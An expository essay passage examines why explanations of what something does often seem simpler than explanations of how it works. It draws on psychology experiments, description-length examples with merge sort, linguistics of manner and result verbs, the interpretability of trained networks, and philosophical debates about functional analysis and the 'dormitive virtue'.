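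In a second experiment, 484 adults read the same facts, but the researchers emphasised functional explanations for one group and mechanistic explanations for the other. Things with a shared function received an average rating of 6.07 when functional explanations were emphasised and 5.69 when mechanistic ones were. This difference is small, but it came from emphasis alone. The emphasis did not significantly change the ratings of things with a shared mechanism.

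Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, explain why ignoring the mechanism can be useful. In an example they borrow from Dennett, anyone who recognises an alarm clock can predict that it will ring after the right buttons are pressed, whatever circuits are inside. They also quote William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. A wall stops filings from reaching a magnet, but Romeo will climb the wall or go around it to reach Juliet, so his goal is a better guide to where he will end up than any account of his muscles. In such cases one functional explanation covers many mechanisms, and a person has less to keep in mind. This works only while the clock is working properly, because knowing what it is for does not help anyone find a broken wire.

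### The fit between form and function

Functional explanations are also easy to check, at least roughly. Anyone can see that thick fur looks suited to keeping an animal warm, without knowing how the fur evolved. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, call this match between a thing's form and its function "structure-function fit". In five experiments with 852 adults, they tested whether people use it to judge explanations.

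In the first experiment, 201 people each rated a single explanation of why an invented animal had some trait, such as large paws. Every explanation appealed to evolution by natural selection, in more or less detail, and half also gave the trait's function, meaning what it was good for. People found the more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was given, but detail made no significant difference when one was. However, explanations with a function scored close to 6 out of 7, which left little room for detail to raise the score.

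The second experiment avoided this problem by having 178 people compare two explanations, one more detailed than the other. The average rating was 1.53 on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant a strong preference for the more detailed explanation. Adding a function to both explanations reduced the preference for detail by 1.8 points compared with adding nothing. Adding an equally general sentence about how the population changed over time made no significant difference.

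Liquin and Lombrozo repeated the comparison with explanations about genes and proteins, which a function does not imply. They did this because a function might already imply natural selection, so that people who read about the function would not need the details. The preference for detail was 0.92 without a function and 0.02 with one, so people who were given a function gave almost no weight to how thoroughly an explanation described the mechanism.

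In the third experiment, 161 people compared explanations, and those who had read about functions also rated how well each trait fit its function. These ratings were better predictors of which explanation they preferred than five other ratings, including how important the function was for survival. Fit accounted for 23% of the variation in preferences, so most of the variation must have had other causes.

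These results concern how satisfying people find explanations, and they show why a satisfying explanation can still be wrong. Noses are well suited to holding up glasses, but they did not evolve for that. To reject the explanation that they did, a person has to know that noses came before glasses, and cannot learn this from the fit alone.

### Purposes under time pressure

A teleological explanation accounts for something by its purpose, as in "rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them". Psychologists call this example unwarranted because rocks did not become pointy for that purpose. In Kelemen and Rosset's *The human function compunction* (2009), adults judged sentences such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" with no time pressure or with one of two levels of it. Those under time pressure accepted more unwarranted explanations. They did not make more mistakes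 on control sentences such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", which suggests that hurrying did not simply make them careless.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tried the same thing with people who reject such explanations in their work. According to *The natural design default* (2013), an article in the Boston University magazine Bostonia, they tested 80 scientists from universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT. One group had 3.2 seconds per sentence and the other had no time limit. Rottman and co-authors (2017) later reported that physicists, chemists and geologists accepted markedly more unwarranted explanations by purpose under time pressure, as did students and humanities professors. Errors on the control sentences did not rise in the same way. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society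 magazine, reported that the humanities professors accepted fewer of these explanations than the students, and no more than the scientists. Long education of any kind may therefore matter more than training in physics.

Kelemen and colleagues conclude that people explain things by purposes by default, and that education teaches them to suppress the habit without removing it. Several other findings fit this view:

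- Kelemen (1999) explained to children how physical processes form natural objects such as rocks, and then asked them to choose between explanations. Only the fourth graders shifted away from purposes at all.
- Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues (2017) found the same preference among children in China, so a Western religious upbringing cannot be its only source.
- People with Alzheimer's disease again favour explanations such as "water is there so that animals can drink", as Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* reports from a 2007 study by Lombrozo and others.

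The last experiment by Liquin and Lombrozo makes the time-pressure result less certain. They gave 171 online participants 30 unwarranted purposes and 70 control sentences, with either 4.2 seconds for each item or no time limit. Time pressure raised the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose by about two-thirds. But errors on the control sentences also rose, from 10% to 20%, and the researchers found no evidence that pressure affected responses to purposes more than responses to control sentences.

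Liquin and Lombrozo's participants had less practice than Kelemen and colleagues' participants and no breaks, and online workers may hurry even without a time limit. Kelemen and colleagues also excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of the control sentences right. That rule removes people who were not paying attention, but also people whose accuracy fell on all types of sentence under pressure, so an effect limited to purposes is more likely to appear. It is therefore uncertain whether people are especially quick to accept explanations by purpose.

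Fit again predicted well whether participants accepted a purpose. For example, they rated the fit between colliding particles and chemical reactions at 5.97 out of 7, although particles do not collide "in order to" produce reactions. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of accepting a purpose by about 1.6 under time pressure and by about 2.1 without it. If fit were only a first impression that people correct when they have time, it should have mattered less without a time limit.

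All these experiments concern purposes, which are only one kind of explanation by effects. A bias towards purposes would explain why people accept that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, but not why "this program sorts a list" feels simpler than an account of merge sort. The bias also seems to vary with age and culture. Liquin and Lombrozo cite research in which adults gave purposes for biological traits more often than children did, and Americans did so more often than people in a Quechua-speaking region of Peru.

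### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also feel that they understand a mechanism when they only know what it does. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants rated themselves lower after writing out step by step how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil call their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, so it is more specific than general overconfidence.

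A zipper shows how the illusion might arise. Nearly everyone knows that pulling the slider up joins the two sides. But when someone who has used zippers all her life tries to write down how the slider makes the teeth interlock, she may find that she has no idea.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake their knowledge of what a device does for knowledge of how it does it. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla tested this idea in 2010 by leading people to think more abstractly or more concretely, which in several experiments meant thinking about functions or about mechanisms. According to Liquin and Lombrozo, thinking about functions strengthened the illusion of understanding. This supports the suggestion, but the effect could be due to abstract thinking in general.

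The illusion of explanatory depth does not straightforwardly explain why workings feel complicated. A person who wrongly thinks she understands a zipper should find its workings simpler than they are, at least until she tries to explain them. She would notice the gaps in her explanation only then, while "it joins two pieces of cloth" would still sound complete. Rozenblit and Keil's method exposes gaps in people's knowledge of the workings. If people had to list everything a zipper does under every kind of strain, they might lose confidence in their knowledge of its effects too.

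### When people prefer the workings

People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, had people rate explanations from several sciences. People rated explanations more highly when they included extra information about smaller parts or more basic processes, even though this information added nothing to their logic. For example, an explanation of a psychological finding might mention the brain without the brain playing any part in the argument.

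People can also prefer explanations that include useful detail. Zemla and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, collected explanations from the internet, many of them from a forum where people ask for simple answers. Readers preferred explanations that included more causes, and simplicity did not predict higher ratings. In other experiments, people have preferred explanations with fewer causes, even when the probabilities favoured more complex ones. Those experiments typically asked people to choose between rival accounts of the same evidence, such as one disease or two. A person can prefer an explanation with few assumptions and still want each step to the result explained.

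*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, a 2022 paper reporting five experiments with 1,730 people, finds that a regular connection between two things is less satisfying as an explanation without a mechanism. Some of the experiments used pairs with no obvious link, such as raising twins and noticing a tsunami early. Participants learned how often the two went together and, in some cases, how one led to the other. How often they went together mattered more when participants judged whether one caused the other, and the mechanism mattered more when they judged whether one was a good explanation for the other.

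Children also rate knowing how a thing works above knowing what it is for. In McCarthy, Courtney and Keil's *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types* (2024), 60 children aged 6 to 9 and 30 adults heard about pairs of twins. One twin knew what a thing was for and the other knew how it worked. When asked which twin knew more, every age group chose the one who knew how it worked about two times out of three on average. In an earlier study by Lockhart and others, which the paper cites, children considered knowledge of mechanism more valuable for someone who had to fix an object, but not for someone who had to sell it.

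The adults in McCarthy and colleagues' study also expected the twin who knew the workings to know the function, but the children did not. In a related experiment with 125 children, those who learned only the workings answered questions about function roughly as well as those who had learned it directly. Learning only the function helped 8- and 9-year-olds answer questions about the workings, but 6- and 7-year-olds did no better than chance.

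Some of the disagreement may come from the word "mechanistic". *What is a 'mechanism'?* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2021) distinguishes accounts of how a thing works from accounts of how it came to be. In one experiment, 100 adults watched short animations, such as an owl turning its head almost all the way round. They were more interested in how the twisting works than in how the neck came to exist. Another 100 adults judged prewritten explanations of both kinds, roughly matched for length and complexity, and found the accounts of how things work more informative.

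Joo and colleagues point out that studies in which people prefer purposes often use an origin story as the mechanistic alternative, such as that an animal has a long tail because its feathers grew big and stuck out. Studies in which people value mechanisms more often describe working parts, such as the pump and pipes in a refrigerator. People may therefore prefer purposes to origins without preferring purposes to working parts. These two experiments make the idea plausible but don't test it, because they did not include purposes.

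### Explanations of AI systems

People also use purposes to explain AI systems. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a car did in 14 traffic situations, and had 382 others judge the explanations. The judges rated teleological explanations, such as "it changed lanes to pass a slower car", more highly than counterfactual ones, which describe what the car would have done if something had been different. They also rated explanations more highly the more they seemed to appeal to a purpose. It made no difference whether the judges believed a person or a computer was driving.

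The participants saw the car's behaviour, not its software. The study therefore shows that people like to hear about a self-driving car's goals, but not that they would prefer this to an explanation of how the software picks a lane. A high rating also doesn't mean that the software represents any goal.

An explanation that users like can also give them too much confidence. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed non-experts, 40 in sessions with a researcher and 107 online, how much each piece of information about a case had raised or lowered an AI model's prediction. The participants tried to work out from these single cases how the model behaved overall, and they felt they understood it less after the researchers tested their understanding. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that the participants were overconfident about what the model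 would do as well as about how it worked.

### Which cause explains which feeling

The experiments suggest four possible causes, and each fits some of the results better than others:

| Possible cause | What it best explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| There is less to hold in mind | Functions are easier to learn | Lessons on workings may contain more facts |
| People can see or check the effects | Functions are satisfying when they fit a visible form | Fit explains only part of the ratings |
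| People look for purposes by default | Hurried people accept false purposes | Other errors may rise just as much |
| People don't notice the gaps | Confidence falls when people explain a device | Unnoticed gaps also make workings seem simple |

Having less to hold in mind cannot explain why people find functions satisfying. In their first experiment, Liquin and Lombrozo made an explanation longer by adding a function, and people found it more satisfying. Hopkins and colleagues saw the same effect when they added irrelevant details. A reader's sense that an explanation is good is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to understand.

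Two of Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments help to separate a default tendency towards purposes from a judgement about how well a function fits a form. In the second experiment, some participants learned only that a trait "serves an important function", not which function. This still reduced their preference for mechanistic detail by about 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 for a named function. The mere idea of a purpose seems to have had some influence, since these participants had no named function to compare with the form, although they may have guessed one.

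Conversely, the fourth experiment named the function but replaced the trait with a meaningless phrase, so that 141 people read about "dorastic mintels" instead of a speckled pattern. Naming the function then no longer significantly reduced the preference for detail, which suggests that people need to picture the form before a function can satisfy them. But the effect was not significantly weaker than in the third experiment, which used ordinary traits, so the comparison is only suggestive. Meaningless phrases also remove the familiar concepts that people normally use to understand an explanation, and those concepts may be part of what makes it feel simple.

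## How much of the simplicity comes from concepts we already have?

In abstract algebra, a ring is a set with addition and multiplication that follow a short list of rules. The definition fits in a few lines, but most people need training before they can work with it. A ten-year-old can easily follow a story in which Ana apologises to Ben only so that Ben will have to apologise to her, but explaining that story to someone with no concept of an apology or a grudge would take pages. The ring is simpler by absolute description length, but most people find the story simpler because they already have the concepts it uses.

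For a particular person, a better measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description that uses only concepts the person already has. Each of these concepts counts as a primitive, meaning the description can name it without defining it.

By this measure, the same explanation has different lengths for different people, much as an object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. That choice matters little for a large object, but everyday explanations are so short that teaching one missing concept can take more words than the rest of the explanation.

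A concept that is simple for a person can also be complicated for a machine. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* discusses the concept "actually a tree", as opposed to something that merely looks like one. This concept feels simple to specify and may even have low Kolmogorov complexity, but it could be very complicated when written as a neural network.

### A vocabulary of 16,384 concepts

Suppose a student knows 16,384 concepts, and each is equally likely to come up. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, naming one takes 14 bits.

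Her teacher explains merge sort: "Split the list in half and repeat this on each half. Then compare the front numbers of two pieces, move the smaller onto a new list, and go on until both are empty." This uses about twelve concepts. Four describe the splitting (list, split, half, repeat), and eight describe the merging (compare, front, number, two, smaller, move, new, empty). At 14 bits per concept, the explanation takes 12 × 14 = 168 bits. If the student already has the concept "merge two sorted lists", it replaces the eight merging concepts, and the explanation takes 5 × 14 = 70 bits.

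"It sorts a list" needs only two concepts, or 28 bits, but it leaves out how much work the program does. A fairer alternative would add that the number of comparisons is at most the list's length times the logarithm of that length. That version needs about seven concepts (sort, list, comparison, at most, length, times, logarithm), or 98 bits.

| What the student knows | "It sorts a list" | The same, plus the number of comparisons | How merge sort works |
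|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, but not merging | 28 | 98 | 168 |
| Merging too | 28 | 98 | 70 |
| "Merge sort" as one concept | 28 | 98 | 14 |

After the student learns to merge, the explanation by workings is shorter than the fuller explanation by effects, although the program is the same. Once she has "merge sort" as a single concept, "it's a merge sort" is shorter than even "it sorts a list", and she also learns from it that the program sorts.

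Learning the concept also takes bits. Defining "merge" takes eight concepts, or 112 bits, but each later use saves 98 bits, so by the second use she has saved more than the definition took. Names also get longer as the vocabulary grows, but only slowly. With twice as many concepts, each name takes 15 bits, which raises the 70 bits to 75.

These figures are rough. They leave out the grammar for combining the concepts. Real concepts are also not equally likely to come up, so an efficient code would give "list" a shorter name than "logarithm".

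### Programs and people that learn new concepts

DreamCoder, the computer system in Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), writes programs to solve practice tasks, looks for pieces of code that recur, and saves them as new functions that later programs can call by name, which makes those programs shorter. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, it built a library of around 20 operations. It could then sort a list with five function calls, by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. The same program takes 32 calls using only the functions DreamCoder started with.

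The library made the program practical to find as well as shorter. DreamCoder found the five-call version in less than ten minutes, while Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years. They also note a drawback: a larger library gives the system more options to consider at every step.

People seem to do something similar when they work together. In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) paired up 98 people online. One member of each pair saw two towers of four blocks each and typed instructions, and the other tried to rebuild the towers without seeing them. The same three towers kept returning over twelve rounds.

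Early instructions mostly described single blocks. Later ones used phrases such as "long C" or "upside down U" for a whole tower. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages per round for the same 49 pairs. Mentions of single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6, while mentions of whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. The builders' accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the instructions were shorter.

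The pairs' vocabularies also grew further apart over the twelve rounds. A phrase that was short and clear to one pair might have meant little to another, as we would expect if simplicity depends on the concepts particular people share.

McCarthy and colleagues also built a model to explain why people named towers, rather than half-towers or whole scenes. The model adds a concept to its library when the concept shortens its descriptions of the scenes by more than a fixed penalty for storing it. It would store every scene whole if there were no penalty, and would add no concepts if the penalty were very high. In between, it stores whatever recurs most, which favors towers over pairs of towers because each tower appeared in eight rounds and each pair in only four.

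The new words in the instructions named finished shapes. "Long C" leaves out which block goes down first, so the builder has to supply that. In this task, a concept for a result shortened the explanation of how to build it.

### Do everyday concepts favour effects?

Known concepts can make effects seem simpler than workings only if people have more concepts for effects, or more convenient ones. The names of devices are mixed evidence that they do. "Can opener", "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" describe what the machine does, which is what a buyer most needs to know. But "steam engine" and "ballpoint pen" refer to how the thing works, and "vacuum cleaner" does both. Examples of either kind are easy to find, and they don't show which kind is more common.

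Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether function or structure decides what counts as a clock or a chair. A sundial and a quartz watch share almost no parts, so function seems to be what makes both of them timekeepers. Function is less useful for distinguishing a guitar from a violin, because both make music and people tell them apart largely by how they are built and played. A stopped clock is still a clock even though it no longer tells the time, so its intended purpose may matter more than its actual effects.

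If function decides what counts as a clock, anyone with the concept "clock" already knows the main effect of every clock and doesn't need it described. They would still need a description of how the gears inside are arranged. This would make a clock's effects simpler to explain than its workings, for a reason unrelated to how complicated clocks are.

In linguistics, *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* (Levin and Rappaport Hovav, 2008) draws a related distinction between verbs that specify a result and verbs that specify a manner. "Clean" specifies a result. Someone can clean a dress by soaking it or pouring bleach over it, but the dress has to end up cleaner. "Wipe" specifies a manner, so there is no contradiction in saying that someone wiped the table and it is still dirty.

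They propose that a verb can specify only one of the two in each use. To convey both, a speaker has to add words, as in "cleaned the table by wiping it". Result verbs therefore let people report an effect in one word without saying how it came about.

Levin and Rappaport Hovav argue that "cut" normally specifies only a separation, because people can cut an orange with a knife, a metal string or a laser beam. The verb looks like an exception because cutting seems to require a sharp edge as well. In "she cut at the rope", the verb specifies how she handles the blade instead of the separation, and the rope may stay in one piece.

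Beavers and Koontz-Garboden (2012), in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning*, argue that some verbs specify both manner and result. They test for a result by adding a denial that anything changed, as in "Shane broke the vase, but nothing is different about it", which is a contradiction. "Electrocute", "drown" and "guillotine" also produce contradictions, and each specifies how the victim came to harm. The cooking verbs "braise" and "sauté" behave similarly. The dispute is partly about how verbs store their meanings, and Mima (2025), in *Various Explanations for Manner/Result Complementarity*, reviews several accounts of why verbs tend to specify only one of the two.

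English verbs give mixed support to the idea that we have more ready-made words for effects than for workings. Many verbs name a result and leave the manner open, but many others name a manner. Levin and Rappaport Hovav count tool verbs such as "hammer", "saw" and "shovel" as manner verbs, so a tool's name can become a word for a way of acting. Verbs like "sauté" show that one word can cover both manner and result when people need it often enough.

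The manner of an action is also different from its internal workings. "Jog" describes a repeated movement of the arms and legs that any bystander can see, but not the muscles and nerves that produce it. Both kinds of verb mostly describe what is visible from the outside. Any bias in everyday vocabulary may be towards what people can observe, and the internal parts of a machine are usually hidden.

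### Why designed machines have workings that people can explain

Engineers often give people the concepts they need to understand a machine. For example, a person using a database thinks of rows in a table, and can add or look up a row without knowing where the computer keeps the data. An abstraction layer is an artefact, such as this database, together with a simple and accurate story about it. The story is simple if a person can easily grasp it with the concepts she already has, and accurate if she can treat the artefact as if it were as simple as the story without being surprised or harmed.

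A simple explanation causes trouble when it is inaccurate. By convention, a web service returns the error code 403 when it denies someone access, so one programmer who received this code from a cloud service spent some time changing how a script logged in. The service had actually returned 403 because the project named in the script's request did not exist yet.

A designed machine usually has several layers, one inside another. A driver can use a car by knowing what the pedals and steering wheel do. A mechanic divides the car into an engine, a transmission and other assemblies, each with its own explanation, and can divide the engine further. At every level, the explanation covers what a few parts do and how they fit together.

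Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, arranged as ten assemblies of ten sub-assemblies with ten parts each. At 14 bits for each name, a flat list of the parts takes 14,000 bits. A layered description takes 15,540 bits, because it consists of 111 short descriptions (one for the machine, ten for the assemblies and a hundred for the sub-assemblies) that each name ten things. But a reader needs only one short description at a time, and each takes 140 bits. Layers make the workings easier to understand without shortening the complete description.

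Designers have practical reasons to build parts that can be described briefly. Many people work on the same car, and none of them can keep all of it in mind. A programmer who has written a complicated stretch of code will often turn it into a function with a name and a one-line description, so she can use it later without remembering the details. Designers develop a part and its description together, and each limits the other. If a part takes too long to describe, they may redesign it.

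### Artefacts found by search

Training a neural network produces an artefact in another way, by searching for weights that score well. An ordinary score doesn't reward a network for having parts that people can describe. Among programs that do a given job, tangled ones probably far outnumber tidy ones, so a search that ignores tidiness will tend to end at a tangled one.

This would make the effects of a trained network much easier to explain than its workings. A network that tells dogs from cats has a clear explanation at the top level, because a user puts in a picture and gets back a label, but nobody wrote explanations for the levels below. If this argument is right, part of the apparent simplicity of a network's effects comes from how people made it, and a designed program with the same effects could have workings far easier to explain.

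Living things are the most obvious counterexample. Evolution is a search without a designer, but animals have parts that people can partly understand, such as bones for support, muscles that pull and a tube that food passes through. *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, reports the same at smaller scales. Parts of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Biologists can also make bacteria follow different chemicals by swapping their receptor circuits.

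A plausible reason for this comes from Wolfram Science, which argues that natural selection can shape a system successfully only if its components behave simply and somewhat independently, much as in engineering. When parts are independent, a change can improve one without breaking the others. The same reasoning might apply to training networks.

A defender of the argument can answer that people need stories about what the modules do as well as the modules themselves, and evolution doesn't supply those stories. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand how they work. Textbooks may make organisms seem easier to understand than they are, since they mostly contain the mechanisms that biologists have worked out. How understandable an animal seems also depends on the observer. The inside of another mammal makes more sense to most people than the inside of a jellyfish,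 perhaps because they already have concepts for a heart and a stomach.

Living things are therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that search produces nothing people can understand. They don't refute the weaker claim that people must find the parts and write the explanations afterwards, which can take a very long time.

The line between design and search is also unclear. Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years by keeping the ones they liked, doctors had a smallpox vaccine before anyone had a clear concept of a virus, and engineers test and revise their work too. Design does differ from search, but the difference is one of degree. A designer usually learns something general from a failed test, such as that a service sometimes returns nothing where she expected text. She then corrects her understanding of the program as well as its code, whereas a training step changes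 only the weights. But many designers also try things until something works.

Design does not guarantee understanding either. If someone sent Isaac Newton a smartphone, he could work out very little about it, even though engineers designed every part. He would probably do much better with the manuals and all the textbooks needed to read them. People today are born knowing no more about smartphones than Newton did, yet some understand them by the age of 30. The phone is equally complicated in both cases, so the difference must lie in the concepts each person has had a chance to learn.

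Some tasks may have no solution that can be explained briefly. Networks can turn a picture of a horse into a similar picture of a zebra, and doing this well probably requires a lot of detailed information about both animals. A designer might be able to describe each piece of a program for this task without grasping the whole. The difficulty of explaining a network that does such a task would come from the task, so designing the program instead of finding it by search would not remove it. We don't know how much of the difficulty of explaining real networks comes from their tasks and how much from search. That depends partly on whether networks already use concepts that people share.

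### Experts

If known concepts make explanations simple, some workings that beginners find hard should be easy for experts. McCarthy and colleagues give an example from cooking. A new cook may need to be told "melt 30g butter in the small pan, then stir in 30g of flour", while an experienced one needs only "make a roux". The experienced cook can follow the short version because she already knows the steps it stands for.

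Like experts in other fields, expert programmers can recall far more from a glance at relevant material than novices can. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) suggest in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* that this may be because experts have organised what they know into meaningful chunks. A chunk would work like the concept "merge" in the example above, by letting one name stand for many details.

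Two experiments in Adelson's *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers* (1981) indicate that novices represent the details of how a program functions, while experts form more abstract representations of what it does. Expertise might therefore draw people towards effects instead of making workings simpler.

The two findings are compatible if experts think about what each part of a program does. An expert might represent merge sort as "split the list, sort the halves, merge them". Each phrase describes what a step does but not how, and together they explain how the whole program works. A novice who follows the same program line by line also represents its workings, but at a lower level and with many more pieces. Experts' knowledge of programs does seem to have several layers, with links between them that novices generally lack.

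Adelson's result could also mean that experts remember only the effect of the whole program. Such memory studies cannot show which explanation experts find simpler, because a person may remember what a program does and still find its workings easy to follow. A more direct test would teach unfamiliar programs to people who know merging and to equally experienced people who do not. Each group would learn some programs by their effects and others by their workings, and both kinds of explanation would teach the same facts. If the simplicity comes from known concepts, the first group should find the workings of programs that use merging easier to learn than the second group does, and the two groups should do equally well on everything else.

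## When does an explanation by effects explain something, and when does it only rename it?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors ask a medical student why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. They applaud and admit him to the profession. The reply is short and uses only concepts the doctors already have. Most philosophers since have thought it worthless, so simplicity alone doesn't make an explanation by effects a good one.

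### What is wrong with a dormitive virtue

Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, collects the objections to the student's reply. The two main ones form a dilemma. Written out in full, the reply is:

Opium reliably causes sleep because opium has a dormitive virtue.

"Having a dormitive virtue" may mean "reliably causing sleep". In that case both halves of the sentence state the same fact, so it is circular. Alternatively, the virtue may be a separate thing inside the opium that produces the sleep. The sentence is then no longer circular, but the sleep is the only evidence for this thing, and nobody can say anything more about it.

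The philosopher Charles Peirce describes the circular version in a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009). The student replaces a concrete predicate, "puts people to sleep", with an abstract noun. John Locke made a similar complaint about "faculties" in the seventeenth century. He thought that crediting digestion to a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting.

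Other philosophers object that the reply leaves out the causal detail. Taylor quotes a fuller account by Jennifer McKitrick, in which opium contains alkaloids such as morphine. These resemble peptides that the body makes and cause sleep by binding to opiate receptors in the brain.

But the student's reply does have some content. Taylor points out that it directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Suppose patients only took opium at bedtime, in a dark room, from a doctor who promised them a good night's sleep. The darkness or the promise might have put them to sleep. If the opium did it, people who unknowingly swallow some at noon should also become drowsy, and an experiment could show that they don't.

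The reply also answers some questions better than others. If Laura took opium and Sarah didn't, the opium's power to cause sleep helps explain why Laura fell asleep first. It hardly helps explain why opium has this power, which is what the doctors asked.

Psychologists use many labels of this kind. One is the Garcia effect, the tendency to avoid a food after it has been followed by nausea, an example Bechtel and Abrahamsen take from the philosopher Robert Cummins. If we are told that a man avoids oysters "because of the Garcia effect", we learn that he was probably once ill after eating them, but not why illness puts people off a food. Cummins argues that such effects themselves need explaining.

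### Functional analysis

In 1975 Cummins proposed a more informative kind of explanation, functional analysis, which breaks a complex capacity down into simpler ones and describes how they are organised. "Split the list, sort the halves, merge them" is a functional analysis of one way to sort. Neither splitting nor merging is itself sorting, so the analysis does more than rename the capacity. However, it describes only the operations, not the physical parts that carry them out.

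Many philosophers concluded that psychologists can explain the mind without neuroscience. Barberis separates this view into two claims, that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are distinct kinds of explanation and that neither depends on the other. Piccinini and Craver (2011) deny both claims in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*. They call functional analyses "sketches of mechanisms", which become full mechanistic explanations once someone fills in the missing structure.

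Their argument builds on a more general point about models. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, shows that a model can predict something very accurately without explaining it. One of his examples is Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is a whole number from 3 upwards. For n = 3 the formula gives 6,562, hydrogen's red line, and for n = 4 it gives 4,861, a blue-green line. The formula doesn't show why hydrogen gives off these colours.

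Craver's main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve cell. The equations predicted many features of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. Other researchers later found the mechanism that explains the pulse.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this point into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argued that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to real parts of the mechanism, their activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies between variables plausibly correspond to causal relations between those things.

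One model they discuss describes people who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. If φ is how far one finger's cycle runs ahead of the other's, the model says that

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and parallel movement becomes unstable when the ratio drops below 1/4. The equation predicts the switch, but a and b do not stand for any muscle or nerve, so under Kaplan and Craver's requirement the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

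### Are functional analyses only sketches?

Piccinini and Craver's argument has five steps:

1. A functional analysis explains something a system does by describing other things that happen in the system and how they are organised.
2. Nothing can happen without objects that take part in it. Merging, for example, requires something that merges.
3. An account that describes what happens but omits the objects is therefore incomplete.
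4. Adding the objects turns the account into a mechanistic explanation.
5. A functional analysis is therefore an incomplete mechanistic explanation.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, notes that critics accept that operations and objects depend on each other but deny that an account of the operations alone must be incomplete. Merge sort, for example, can run on many kinds of processor, and an explanation that named the transistors of one of them would be wrong about the others. Rumana concedes this for explanations of general types of behaviour, but argues that an account of the operations alone is incomplete as a full explanation of a single event.

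A functional analysis may be enough to explain even a single event if the question is narrow. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1969), people memorised a short list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer whether or not the number was on the list.

Suppose the list has six numbers. Someone who stops at the first match makes 3.5 checks on average when the number is there, and six when it isn't. Equal times suggest that people make all six checks either way. This explains, without mentioning neurons, why they were no faster when the number was on the list. Rumana proposes that functional analysis might still be distinct because it depends on an analysis of the task, provided that tasks don't depend on the mechanisms that perform them.

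Functional analyses can also predict well. A commenter on Piccinini's blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, which summarises the argument, cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's model of how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The model's predictions were about 90% accurate, which the commenter considers too good for a model that explains nothing. But accuracy doesn't show that a model explains, because Balmer's formula is more accurate still. The commenter's stronger reason is that the model seems to support claims about what people would do if the puzzle were different.

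Craver warns that a functional analysis, like the dormitive virtue, can name an ability without explaining it. Diagrams of the mind often contain boxes labelled with words such as "encode", "process" or "represent". He calls these words filler terms and considers them harmless as long as everyone remembers that the details are missing. When people forget, they may think a box labelled "language processing" explains how someone understands a sentence.

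### When leaving out the workings improves the explanation

Some philosophers argue that an explanation can be better for leaving out the workings. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in 1975. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the shapes and rigidity of the peg and board. Calculating the movement of every atom would give the same result, but it would obscure the few facts that matter with irrelevant detail.

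The geometry also applies to other pegs, whether wood or steel. A square peg's diagonal is √2 times its side, so the peg fits through the round hole only if its side is at most about 0.71 inches.

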